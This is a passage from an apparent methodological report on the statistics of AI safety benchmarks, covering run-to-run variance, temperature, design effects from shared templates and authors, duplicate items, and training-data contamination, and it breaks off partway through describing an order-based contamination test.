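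The pooled standard error of 0.54% is too large for the failure rate on the 50 items themselves. Only variation between runs of the same item matters for that rate, and only two items show any, which gives a standard error of about 0.28%. The pooled figure is therefore wrong for both rates. It would be right if the 30 failures had occurred among 1,000 different items, each drawn independently and run once.

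The reruns were still useful because they showed which two items fail and how often. That information matters when a user can repeat a request, but a few runs are easy to misread. An item that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs in a row. An evaluator who sees five passes and estimates the item's failure rate as zero would predict no failures in 60 attempts, but the chance of at least one is 95%.

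In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) reduce this error by estimating the distribution of item rates from all the items' counts together, then averaging over it. This is de Finetti's mixture, with runs independent given each item's rate. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 runs per task. Using only ten of those runs per task, they estimated the probability that a model succeeds in all of 60 attempts. Their average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 when they plugged in each task's observed success rate.

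The method can't make up for having few items. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, five runs per problem gave 95% intervals 25 to 30 points wide for such repeated-attempt measures. Tironi and colleagues attribute the width to the small number of problems.

### Lowering the temperature

Another way to reduce variation between runs is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the purpose is to study the model at that lower temperature.

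He gives the example of true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. Suppose the item failure rates at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, every item with a rate below one half always passes and every item above one half always fails. The within-item variance disappears, but the between-item variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error from one run per item stays the same, and reruns can no longer reduce it.

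Lowering the temperature can also change the average. If the items' failure rates range evenly from 0 to two thirds, the average failure rate is 33% at temperature 1 and 25% at temperature 0. The bias could be much worse for safety benchmarks. If a model gives a harmful one-token answer 1% of the time on every item at the temperature its users have, it would never give one at temperature 0, and the evaluators would report no failures.

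Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark. At a temperature of 0.8, more of the noise came from variation between runs than from variation between questions. The reverse was true at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. Zhang and colleagues compared deterministic decoding with the average of 50 runs at a temperature of 0.7. With deterministic decoding, Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on the reasoning benchmark MuSR (24.8% versus 29.0%) but higher on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval (74.5% versus 71.1%). An evaluator therefore can't correct for the bias of deterministic decoding by assuming that it always goes in the same direction.

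Miller's alternative is to use the probability the model gives to the wrong answer as the item's score. This removes the within-item variance without changing the model's behaviour, but it only works when a single token determines the outcome. That excludes agent tasks and most harmful requests that call for a long answer.

### How much results vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three models in two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 attempts. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points.

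Runs at temperature 0 are not always deterministic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the infrastructure that runs the model. A tiny difference can change one token, which changes the context for every token after it. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and ended up using different strategies to solve the task.

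A spread of several points is about what independent runs would produce, so it isn't evidence that something is wrong with the runs. Ten independent scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points typically have a gap of 4.6 points between the best and the worst. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, estimates from 60,000 runs that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. Those numbers are for the same 500 tasks, and more runs won't show whether the gain extends to other tasks.

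A total score can also stay stable while results on individual items vary a lot. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that over five runs of the model GLM-5.1, a quality score out of 100 had a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases had mixed results, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent solved 47 of 107 operations research tasks at least once in three runs, but only 14 in all three. One SaaS-Bench task received scores from 0 to 0.68 in different runs, even though every run started from the same state.

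Some totals are far less stable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), repeated evaluations of one unchanged agent had standard deviations ranging from 4.5 points on the benchmark τ³ to 20.8 on PinchBench. These figures are rough because each comes from only four or five evaluations, but you can learn very little from a single score when the standard deviation is near 20 points.

### When runs agree more than they should

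Several studies have checked whether the number of failures in repeated runs fits a binomial distribution, as it should if the runs are independent and share one failure rate. Counts that vary more than expected under a binomial distribution are overdispersed.

Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, tested this on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. They began with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that predicts each success rate from one number for the agent's ability and one for the task's difficulty. They then fitted a beta-binomial version, which draws the rate for each agent and task from a beta distribution around that prediction. A parameter κ controls how close the rate stays to the prediction. Two runs of the same agent on the same task have correlation 1/(κ + 1). The beta-binomial version fitted both benchmarks markedly better.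 The ranking of agents hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in computer security. Ten models searched for 95 known software vulnerabilities, with and without extra background information, in four identical passes. In 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability at least once, it missed it in at least one other pass. Even so, the passes agreed more than the binomial Rasch model predicted. The beta-binomial version improved expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts data left out of the fit, by 155 points (standard error 21). This isn't fully independent confirmation, because Buran and Čadek are also among the authors.

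These results could occur without the runs influencing one another. A Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI model. If one model is unusually good at finding a particular bug, its four passes will agree more than the Rasch model predicts, even if they are independent given that model's own rate on that bug. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found that a beta-binomial model fitted better on GAIA, an agent benchmark. Agents there solved many tasks either always or never, so differences between tasks could account for much of the excess.

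Failure counts alone can't show whether repeated runs of the same item are dependent. By de Finetti's theorem, runs whose order carries no information look like independent draws from some failure rate, so a critic can always attribute extra agreement between runs to an unusual rate for that model and task. Evidence of dependence has to come from information that distinguishes the runs, such as when they took place or which server handled them.

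Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt 50 times, and their results may contain evidence that outcomes within a run are not always independent. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the best and worst single-run scores of Llama 3.1 8B were 18.6 points apart. Based on the reported standard errors, scores from independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so 50 of them should span only about 3 points. The same calculation predicts a span of 2.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, which matches the observed span, and 3.0 for Ministral 8B, where the observed span was 3.1. Independent runs explain those two models' results very well, but they can't plausibly explain Llama's. Something probably affected many problems in the same run, perhaps a server fault or a limit that cut answers short.

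## Items that share a template or an author

Items made from one template have less in common than repeated runs of one item, which share the whole prompt, but the words around the template's blank can still determine the outcome. If they do, 400 such items provide much less information about the population failure rate than 400 unrelated ones. Evaluators can calculate how much less from the number of items per template and how strongly the outcomes within each template agree.

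### Why fillings of one template agree

One template in the refusal benchmark is about tricking a pensioner. A model that has learned to refuse requests to cheat old people will probably refuse all ten versions, because the words that trigger the refusal appear in every one. Another template might present its request as dialogue for a film. If training has made the model lenient about fiction, it will give a harmful answer to most of that template's fillings. The filling can still affect the outcome, which would explain why the two templates with failures had only five and three in their ten items.

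Some evidence from outside safety suggests that models respond to the wording that items share. De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions from 118 expert-written rules for maintaining industrial equipment. Each question describes sensor readings and asks what a technician should do about them. When the researchers inverted the conditions in the questions, so that the original answers became wrong, the best model still chose the original answer 63% of the time. It apparently relied more on the general look of a question than on the detail that had changed.

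Each template therefore has its own failure rate, the share of failures among all possible fillings of its blank. If nothing distinguishes one filling from another in advance, the outcomes within a template are exchangeable, and this rate is their latent failure rate. If the rates also differ between templates, the outcomes are exchangeable within each template but not when pooled, which statisticians call partial exchangeability. A cluster is a group of items that share a source, such as a template, an author or a text passage.

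### The design effect

The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two items from the same cluster. Write s² for the variance of a single outcome, μ(1 − μ), and τ² for the variance of the template rates. Two fillings of one template have covariance τ², for the same reason that two runs of one item have a covariance equal to the variance of the item rates. So

ρ = τ² / s²

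If all templates have the same failure rate, ρ is 0. If every template either always fails or always passes, ρ is 1.

Now suppose each cluster has m items. The variance of the number of failures in one cluster is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

ms² + m(m − 1)ρs² = ms²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With G independent clusters there are n = Gm items. The variance of the total is G times the variance for one cluster, and dividing it by n² gives the variance of the estimated rate:

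Var(μ̂) = (s²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the naive formula, and the factor in square brackets is the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who studied surveys that sample several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise estimate of the rate.

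The pair counts from the refusal benchmark are enough to estimate ρ. Both items failed in 13 of the 1,800 same-template pairs, or 0.722%. Two independent items with a failure rate of 2% would both fail 0.04% of the time. The difference, 0.682%, is the covariance, and dividing it by s² = 0.02 × 0.98 gives ρ = 0.348. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.348, or about 4.1, and the effective sample size is about 97. The standard error is therefore 1.4 percentage points, twice the naive 0.7.

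If ρ stays at 0.348 and the failure rate at 2%, other ways to build the benchmark would give these results:

| Templates | Fillings of each | Items | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 2.21 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 97 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 105 | 1.37 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 113 | 1.32 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 167 | 1.08 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.70 |

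The extra fillings help, since keeping only one per template would leave 40 items. But the benefit soon levels off. With 40 templates, the effective sample size can't exceed 40/ρ, or 115, however many fillings there are. Spreading the same 400 items over 80 templates would raise the effective sample size far more than writing another 3,600 fillings for the original 40.

Rerunning items is a special case in which each item is a cluster and its runs are the members. In the example of 50 items with 20 runs each, the design effect was about 15, so the 1,000 runs gave only about as much information as 66 separate items.

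The estimate of 0.348 for ρ is very uncertain because it depends on two templates. Without the template that failed five times, it would be 0.22, and without the one that failed three times, it would be 0.44. If the eight failures had fallen in eight different templates, the estimate would have been slightly below zero, and the evaluators would have seen no sign of clustering.

Small correlations also matter when clusters are large. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives an example with 25 items per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, which produces a design effect of 3.4 and an effective sample size of 29% of the number of items. DiagnosticIQ has both large clusters and a high correlation. De Silva and colleagues estimate its effective sample size at about 130, little more than the number of rules. With an average of 57 questions per rule, that implies a ρ of about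 0.9. A score of 74% would have a standard error of about 0.5 points on 6,690 independent questions, but 3.9 points on 130. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that the top three models, which scored within one point of each other, were indistinguishable when compared rule by rule.

ρ depends on the model and the definition of a failure as well as on the benchmark. On the same items, a model that responds to the wording of requests will have a higher ρ than one that responds to their content. To see why the definition of a failure matters, suppose a grader scores harmfulness from 1 to 10 and evaluators count every score above some threshold as a failure. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that the correlation between pass/fail outcomes changes with the threshold, and that the correlation between the raw scores can't be used in its place. In an experiment with data from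 documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations when the threshold was set at the median and about 621 when it was set at the 95th percentile. An evaluator who moves the threshold from "any help" to "detailed help" therefore has to estimate the effective sample size again.

### Near-copies in safety datasets

Kaur writes that safety benchmarks come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. Few benchmarks publish a list of these families, so researchers look for them by giving every pair of items a similarity score, with 1 for identical texts. They treat an item as a duplicate if its score with another item reaches a chosen threshold.

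Using a threshold of 0.85, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that only about 11% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from the mathematics set GSM8K. At the same threshold, 16% of the items in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of a GSM8K sample of the same size.

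Benchmarks also overlap. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) searched for similar items across four safety benchmarks and classed around 30% of each as redundant, rising to 40% for AIR-Bench. Some of this overlap is deliberate. SaladBench, for example, includes items from the older datasets DoNotAnswer and ToxicChat. A developer who reports low failure rates on both SaladBench and DoNotAnswer has therefore partly reported the same result twice.

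These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Zhu and colleagues built their own benchmark with software agents that normally remove only items with a similarity above 0.9. They found that this left too many near-copies, so they lowered the threshold to 0.75. No threshold is correct in general, which makes a comparison set such as GSM8K useful. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because a collection of harmful requests covers a narrower range of subjects and phrases than you might expect from its size, and some similarity comes from the subject itself.

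Benchmark developers know which items they made from the same template and can publish that information. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) publishes it. The benchmark has 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as sending data to an outside recipient. The two situations in a pair differ in one fact that determines whether the action is safe. All six models tested responded less to that fact when choosing what to do next than when judging whether the action was safe.

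The 300 pairs belong to 43 template families, about seven pairs to a family. Chen and colleagues repeated their main analyses with families as the units instead of pairs, and then left out each family in turn. Their conclusions held, and only one effect, which was already close to zero, changed sign when they left out a family. Sharing templates probably had little influence on the main results because these are differences within pairs. If a template's wording makes a model more cautious in both the safe and the unsafe version, subtracting one from the other removes most of that added caution.

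Templates are useful for controlled comparisons. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) mention bias tests that use demographic templates. If only the group mentioned in a sentence changes, a consistent difference in the answers is evidence that the group caused it. The shared wording makes these comparisons more precise but makes the estimate of the average failure rate over all items less precise.

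Developers rarely publish enough data to work out either effect. In a preliminary review of nine public safety disclosures, Kaur found none that reported how the outcomes depended on one another. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reports four failures among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and in one of the four cases only about half of the responses were bad. The card doesn't give the total number of bad responses, so a reader can't calculate the failure rate per response or the correlation between responses to the same prompt. Kaur proposes that developers report ρ and the effective sample size with every result.

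### Similar wording and similar results

Duplicates matter statistically only if their outcomes agree. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 8 to 14 language models on each of four benchmarks: ANLI (logical inference), HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CNN/Daily Mail (summarizing news). For each prompt, they listed every model's result, then compared the lists for different prompts. The similarities between lists disappeared when the researchers shuffled each model's results among the prompts (a permutation test).

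This result is weaker evidence of clustering than it sounds, because models that agree about which prompts are hard would produce the same pattern even if no two prompts were related. All the hard prompts would have similar lists, and so would all the easy ones. Unequal difficulty alone doesn't make the naive standard error wrong.

Siska and colleagues also asked which prompts had similar results. On CNN/Daily Mail, prompts with similar texts, such as news stories about the economy, tended to have similar results. On ANLI, whose creators had worked hard to make the prompts varied, similar texts did not predict similar results. But ANLI also includes human annotators' explanations of why a model got an item wrong, and items with similar explanations did tend to have similar results. Some annotators wrote that the model had failed to add up numbers or might not know mathematics. The other two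 benchmarks gave no strong evidence either way.

A similarity search can miss clusters. If a model's safety training included little code, two harmful requests with no phrase in common may still fail together because both ask for the answer as computer code. But near-copies might get different outcomes if the model is sensitive to a word that differs between them.

Siska and colleagues also measured how much the mix of prompts affects the scores. They randomly reweighted the prompts 100,000 times, which is like changing each kind of prompt's share of the benchmark. A model's score could shift by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The two best models on ANLI swapped places in about half of the weightings. When the researchers grouped prompts by their results and reweighted the groups, some models moved by as many as five ranks.

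Later work measures similarity of text separately from similarity of results. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) defines one measure of redundancy for how similarly two items are worded and another for how similarly they rank a set of models. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates how many independent signals a benchmark provides, which it calls effective dimensionality, and finds that the number of categories is a poor guide to it. BFCL, a test of whether models can call software functions, has 20 categories but an effective dimensionality of only 1.5, while BigCodeBench has one category and an effective dimensionality of 29. A safety benchmark with 20 categories of harm might likewise measure little more than one general tendency to refuse.

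None of these measures can replace ρ in the design effect, because they describe how results vary across many models, while ρ describes a single model's outcomes. They also depend on which models the researchers include. In BenchScope, the correlation between scores on the benchmarks MATH and MuSR was −0.64 among 188 models and +0.50 among 4,576.

### What an author's items have in common

Items can form a cluster without sharing a template if the same person wrote them. One author may write every request as a polite, complete sentence, while real users write in fragments and make spelling mistakes. An author's idea of harm also affects which requests they write. A security specialist might write mostly about malware and stolen passwords, and consider a request dangerous only if it needs technical skill. Authors have blind spots too. One who has never dealt with stalking may not think to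 ask how to find out where a former partner lives, and one who speaks only English won't test whether the model is easier to fool in Hindi.

The classic evidence that authors leave traces in the items they write comes from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), which studied three datasets written by paid workers. A few workers wrote most of the items. In CommonsenseQA, five of the 132 workers wrote about 70% of the questions. If a model's failure rate differs from author to author, a split this uneven makes the average over all questions no more precise than an average over about ten authors with equal shares.

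The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to guess who had written an item. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five people who wrote the most CommonsenseQA items. The researchers then trained BERT to answer the questions and tested it on items by authors whose work it hadn't seen. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of new authors they tried. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, a test of logical inference, its accuracy was higher than on a random split for some groups of authors and lower for others.

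Geva and colleagues checked whether the new authors had written harder questions. They took the most productive authors one at a time and moved up to 30% of each author's items into the training set. Accuracy on the author's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so unfamiliar style had been a large part of the problem. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed.

The drops don't apply to a safety benchmark, because evaluators don't normally train the model on other items by the same authors. But the experiments show that authors can differ enough for a small model to tell them apart, and that these differences can affect the score. They don't provide a value of ρ for people who write harmful requests.

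Yu and colleagues provide more recent evidence that authors' ideas of harm shape safety benchmarks. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 170 test only for risks and triggers that their authors specified in advance. Only 72 state which risks they cover. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. Many authors working on the same list of well-known risks may also share blind spots, which a collection of their benchmarks would then share.

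A language model that writes items has the same effects as a human author. Nearly 31% of the two million harmful prompts that Zhu and colleagues collected for their benchmark came from language models. They also asked language models to list every category of harm, but the lists changed from one attempt to the next and might have left gaps, so they took the categories from existing benchmarks. To vary the phrasing, they had the models rewrite prompts in roles such as a teacher or a gambler, and in an angry or sarcastic tone. This probably makes the items sound as if many people had written them, but it is less likely to add ideas that the generating model would not have produced otherwise.

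A cluster of items written by one language model can also be very large, because a model can write 10,000 items in an afternoon, while a person may tire after 50. If the model under test is closely related to the one that wrote the items, the two may have learned from much of the same text. The benchmark could then omit the requests that neither developer prepared for.

### Why more items by one author are not enough

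Suppose authors' failure rates vary around the population rate μ with variance α². One author writes n items, and given that author's rate their outcomes are independent. The formula for repeated runs carries over, with one author in place of one item and the author's n items in place of its runs:

Var(μ̂) = α² + [μ(1 − μ) − α²] / n

When all the items come from one author, adding more doesn't reduce the author variance, α². If the population failure rate is 2% and authors' rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the standard error is 1.2 points with 400 items from one author. With 40,000 items it is still 1.0 points, although the naive formula would give 0.07. Ten authors who write 40 items each would bring it down to 0.77 points, because the author term becomes α²/10.

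The intracluster correlation ρ in this example is 0.0001/0.0196, or about 0.005. Even a correlation this small limits the effective sample size of a single author's items to 1/ρ, which is 196 here, however many items the author writes.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how people rate AI answers, turns the same formula around. To get the precision of n₀ independent observations from a single cluster, you need

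n₀(1 − ρ) / (1 − n₀ρ)

observations. If ρ is 0.05, the precision of 10 independent items takes 19 items, and the precision of 19 takes 361. No number of items gives the precision of 20. Researchers have measured this kind of ceiling for repeated ratings of one answer by a language model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones on the benchmark VerifyBench. Even the model with the least correlated ratings could never have reached two.

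An evaluator can't detect the author's effect in a benchmark with only one author. Every pair of items shares that author, so no pair needs to covary more than any other, and the outcomes may pass every check of exchangeability. The author could also keep writing similar items indefinitely, so by de Finetti's theorem the outcomes have a latent failure rate, but it is only the long-run share of failures among this author's items. The naive standard error is correct for that rate, and a Bayesian update on the results gives sensible predictions for the author's next item. Neither shows how far another author's rate might be from this one, because estimating α² requires at least two authors.

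The author's rate may be enough for some evaluators. A company that wants to know whether a new model is worse than the last one can learn something useful by running both on the same author's items. But presenting the rate as a property of the model in public use is a problem. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark items were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This gap shows that benchmark items come from a narrow region of what people write to language models, though not that they are unlike real misuse, since most of the queries were ordinary and harmless.

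Adding authors helps most when they differ from one another. Ten employees who follow the same written instructions, look at the same examples and send their drafts to the same editor may produce less varied items than ten unrelated authors would. In the formula, the variance due to whatever they share is not divided by the number of authors.

### When authors and templates overlap

Evaluators can sort the same items by template or by author, and often both matter. Suppose five authors each write two fillings for every one of the 40 templates, which again makes 400 items. Each item has the same template as 9 others and the same author as 79 others. If sharing a template adds ρ_T to the correlation between two outcomes and sharing an author adds ρ_A, the design effect is

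1 + 9ρ_T + 79ρ_A

With ρ_T = 0.34 and ρ_A = 0.01, the design effect is 4.85, so the effective sample size is about 82. Grouping the items only by template would give a design effect of about 4.1 and an effective sample size of 98, while grouping them only by author would give about 2.1 and 188. Each of these groupings leaves out some of the pairs that covary.

The evaluators can use the same formula to choose new items. If they kept 400 items but doubled the number of templates to 80, with one filling by each author, the effective sample size would rise to 127. Doubling the number of authors to ten, with one filling each for the original 40 templates, would raise it only to 90. Templates matter more here because ρ_T is so much larger, but the number of authors could easily matter more for items that follow no template.

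Now suppose that each of the five authors instead writes eight templates and all their fillings. Each item still shares its template with 9 others and its author with 79, so the design effect is the same. But every template now belongs to one author, so items by different authors share neither. The evaluators can treat the five authors as independent clusters, which also accounts for the shared templates, though five clusters are too few for a reliable standard error. When every author fills every template, the items can't be split into independent groups this way, because items by different authors share templates and items from different templates share authors. Ordinary clustered standard errors assume independent groups, so they need to be extended to handle both groupings at once.

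SameFact is close to the simpler arrangement. Its situations come from three settings (code repositories, data handling and access control), and its 43 template families form 51 combinations of family and setting, so at least 35 families occur in only one setting. Chen and colleagues ran their analysis with both groupings and reached the same conclusions.

Overlap is greatest when one grader scores every item, because the whole benchmark then forms one cluster. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses benchmarks judged by language models, where part of the error comes from how a particular judge treats a particular system, such as being lenient towards its style of answer. Adding items doesn't reduce this part of the error; only adding judges does. If a benchmark has one author as well as one judge, adding items reduces neither the error shared through the author nor the error shared through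 the judge.

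## Items that were in the training data

Shared templates and authors make an estimated failure rate less precise than it looks. Contamination, the presence of benchmark items or close copies of them in a model's training data, can also bias the estimate. Public benchmarks are especially prone to it. People quickly copy new ones into repositories, forums and derivative datasets, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), so developers who collect text from the web find it hard to leave every copy out.

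### A mixture of two failure rates

Let c be the share of benchmark items that the model saw in training, f(seen) its failure rate on those items and f(unseen) its failure rate on the others. The expected failure rate on the whole benchmark is

c · f(seen) + (1 − c) · f(unseen)

Suppose the model saw 60% of the items and learned to refuse nearly all of them, so that it fails on 0.5% of the seen items and 5% of the unseen ones. The benchmark then shows

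0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.3%

The failure rate on new requests is 5%, so the benchmark shows less than half of it.

Adding more items while the share of seen ones stays the same makes evaluators more confident in the wrong failure rate. With 400 independent outcomes, a rate of 2.3% has a standard error of 0.75 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 3.8%, which already excludes the correct rate of 5%. With 4,000 items, the interval narrows to between 1.8% and 2.8%.

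Evaluators could correct the estimate if they knew c, the share of items that were in the training data, and f(seen), the failure rate on those items, but they rarely know either. If f(seen) is 0.5%, an observed failure rate of 2.3% implies a rate on unseen items of 2.3% when c is zero, 5% when c is 60% and 18.5% when c is 90%.

### Why the outcomes can still look exchangeable

If each item had a 60% chance of entering the training data, independently of the others, and the evaluators didn't know which ones did, every outcome would have a 2.3% chance of being a failure, whatever the other outcomes were. The outcomes would therefore be exchangeable, and no test based only on them could detect a problem.

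De Finetti's theorem implies that these outcomes have a latent failure rate. Here it is 2.3%, the share of failures the evaluators would find if they kept adding items that each had a 60% chance of having been in the training data. A request written after training ended could not have been in that data, so its probability of failure is 5%. Replacing a listed item with this request would more than double the probability of failure in that position, so the request is not exchangeable with the listed items, even if the evaluators shuffle the list.

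The evaluators know that the listed items, unlike future requests, were available before training ended. They therefore have enough reason to reject, or at least doubt, exchangeability between the two before anyone runs the model.

### Exposure arrives in blocks

Whether an item was in the training data tends to depend on its release date, source and template, because a developer who downloads a benchmark file gets every item in it. The convenient assumption that items are exposed independently is therefore unrealistic.

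Release dates are the easiest to check. If a benchmark came out after the developer stopped collecting training data, the model can't have trained on copies of the published file. If it came out years before that, c could be close to 1. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, recommends that audits record the time between a benchmark's release and the model's training cutoff. If a benchmark combines old and new items, each part has a different c.

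A source's items spread further when other datasets reuse them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that many later studies used AdvBench's requests to measure refusals, and that one collection included the 129 requests that ask for executable code. A developer who trains on that collection has trained on a quarter of AdvBench, possibly without knowing it.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model. One reinforcement-learning dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word. The Olmo team had reported results on ZebraLogic and has since corrected the error.

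Block exposure also creates the correlations that shared templates create. Suppose a benchmark takes 40 items from each of ten sources, and each source is either entirely in the training data, with probability 60%, or entirely absent. A source's failure rate is then either 0.5% or 5%, and the variance of that rate is

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.05 − 0.005)² = 0.00049

Dividing by the variance of a single outcome, 0.023 × 0.977, gives an intracluster correlation of about 0.02. With 40 items per source, the design effect is about 1.8, which raises the standard error from 0.75 to about 1.0 percentage points. The wider 95% interval still ends below 5%, and it is still centred on 2.3% because allowing for clusters corrects the precision of the estimate but not its bias.

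If all 400 items come from one published file, the model has probably seen either nearly all of them or none. Its failure rate on the benchmark is then about 0.5% if it has seen them, or about 5% if it hasn't. The outcomes alone can't show which rate applies to new requests.

### Items the model never saw can benefit too

Exposure to some items can change the results on others. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same task as a test item, or a more general one, in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Developers normally remove test items from training data by searching for matching strings of text. None of the standard methods the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the semantic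 duplicates.

In one experiment, Olmo 3 was trained on copies of half the items in each of three benchmarks. On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, it rose by 11.5 points on the half the model had seen and by 6.5 on the other half. On MBPP, the gains were 17 and 9 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, which suggests that the model had learned patterns specific to each benchmark. This evidence is weaker for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test.

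These experiments used an artificial amount of exposure, so the researchers also tested a realistic one. They estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of test items. Duplicates at that rate still raised accuracy on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points.

*LeakScale* (2026), an experiment with 589,824 model outputs, also found that the effect of exposure extends beyond the exact wording of the items and varies between conditions. No single correction therefore suits every contaminated benchmark.

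These results complicate the mixture formula. If a refusal benchmark behaved the same way, training on 60% of its items might lower the failure rate on the other 40% from 5% to 3%. The failure rate on the whole benchmark would then be 1.5%, and an evaluator who scored the unseen items separately would get 3% instead of 5%. The unseen items on a contaminated list are better evidence about new requests than the seen ones, but they may still share templates, authors and phrasing with items in the training data.

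Seen and unseen items can also differ in difficulty. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate. A model could therefore do better on problems with duplicates even if training on those duplicates had not helped.

### Which way the error goes

Contamination usually makes a model look safer on a refusal benchmark. Published harmful requests are convenient for safety training, and a developer who trains a model to refuse them lowers its failure rate on them specifically. That improvement is real for anyone who sends the model one of those requests. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that earlier access to an item counts as contamination only if it lets the model reach its score by means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. By that standard, training on the benchmark's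 prompts is a problem if the claim is about harmful requests in general, but not if it is only about those prompts.

The benchmark could instead overstate the failure rate on new requests if the training data paired the benchmark's harmful requests with harmful answers, as a collection of successful attacks might.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, training on the test items tends to make the model look more capable and so more dangerous. Mathematics and science benchmarks give an idea of the size of the effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, one trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and the other on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks,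 compared with 42.5% for the clean one. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, the contaminated version scored 40% and the clean one 21.7%, so the model still got most of the problems wrong after training on three copies of them. The two versions scored the same on the AMC23 benchmark.

The direction of the error affects which results remain useful. If a model fails a dangerous-capability test despite having seen the items, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the capability, provided it was trying. A low failure rate on a public refusal benchmark is much weaker evidence of safety, but a high failure rate is a bad sign whether or not the model saw the prompts.

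### Detecting contamination from the order of the items

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) devised a test that doesn't need the data. It relies on the exchangeability of the items' texts, not of the outcomes. If the order of the items in a benchmark file is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other, but a model that was may do so because it has memorized which item follows which.

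A language model assigns a probability to any text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. Researchers work with the logarithm of this number, the log probability. For a benchmark of 1,000 items, the test goes as follows:

1. Cut the published file into 50 consecutive blocks of 20 items.
2. Compute the model's log probability for each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within each block about 50 times and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
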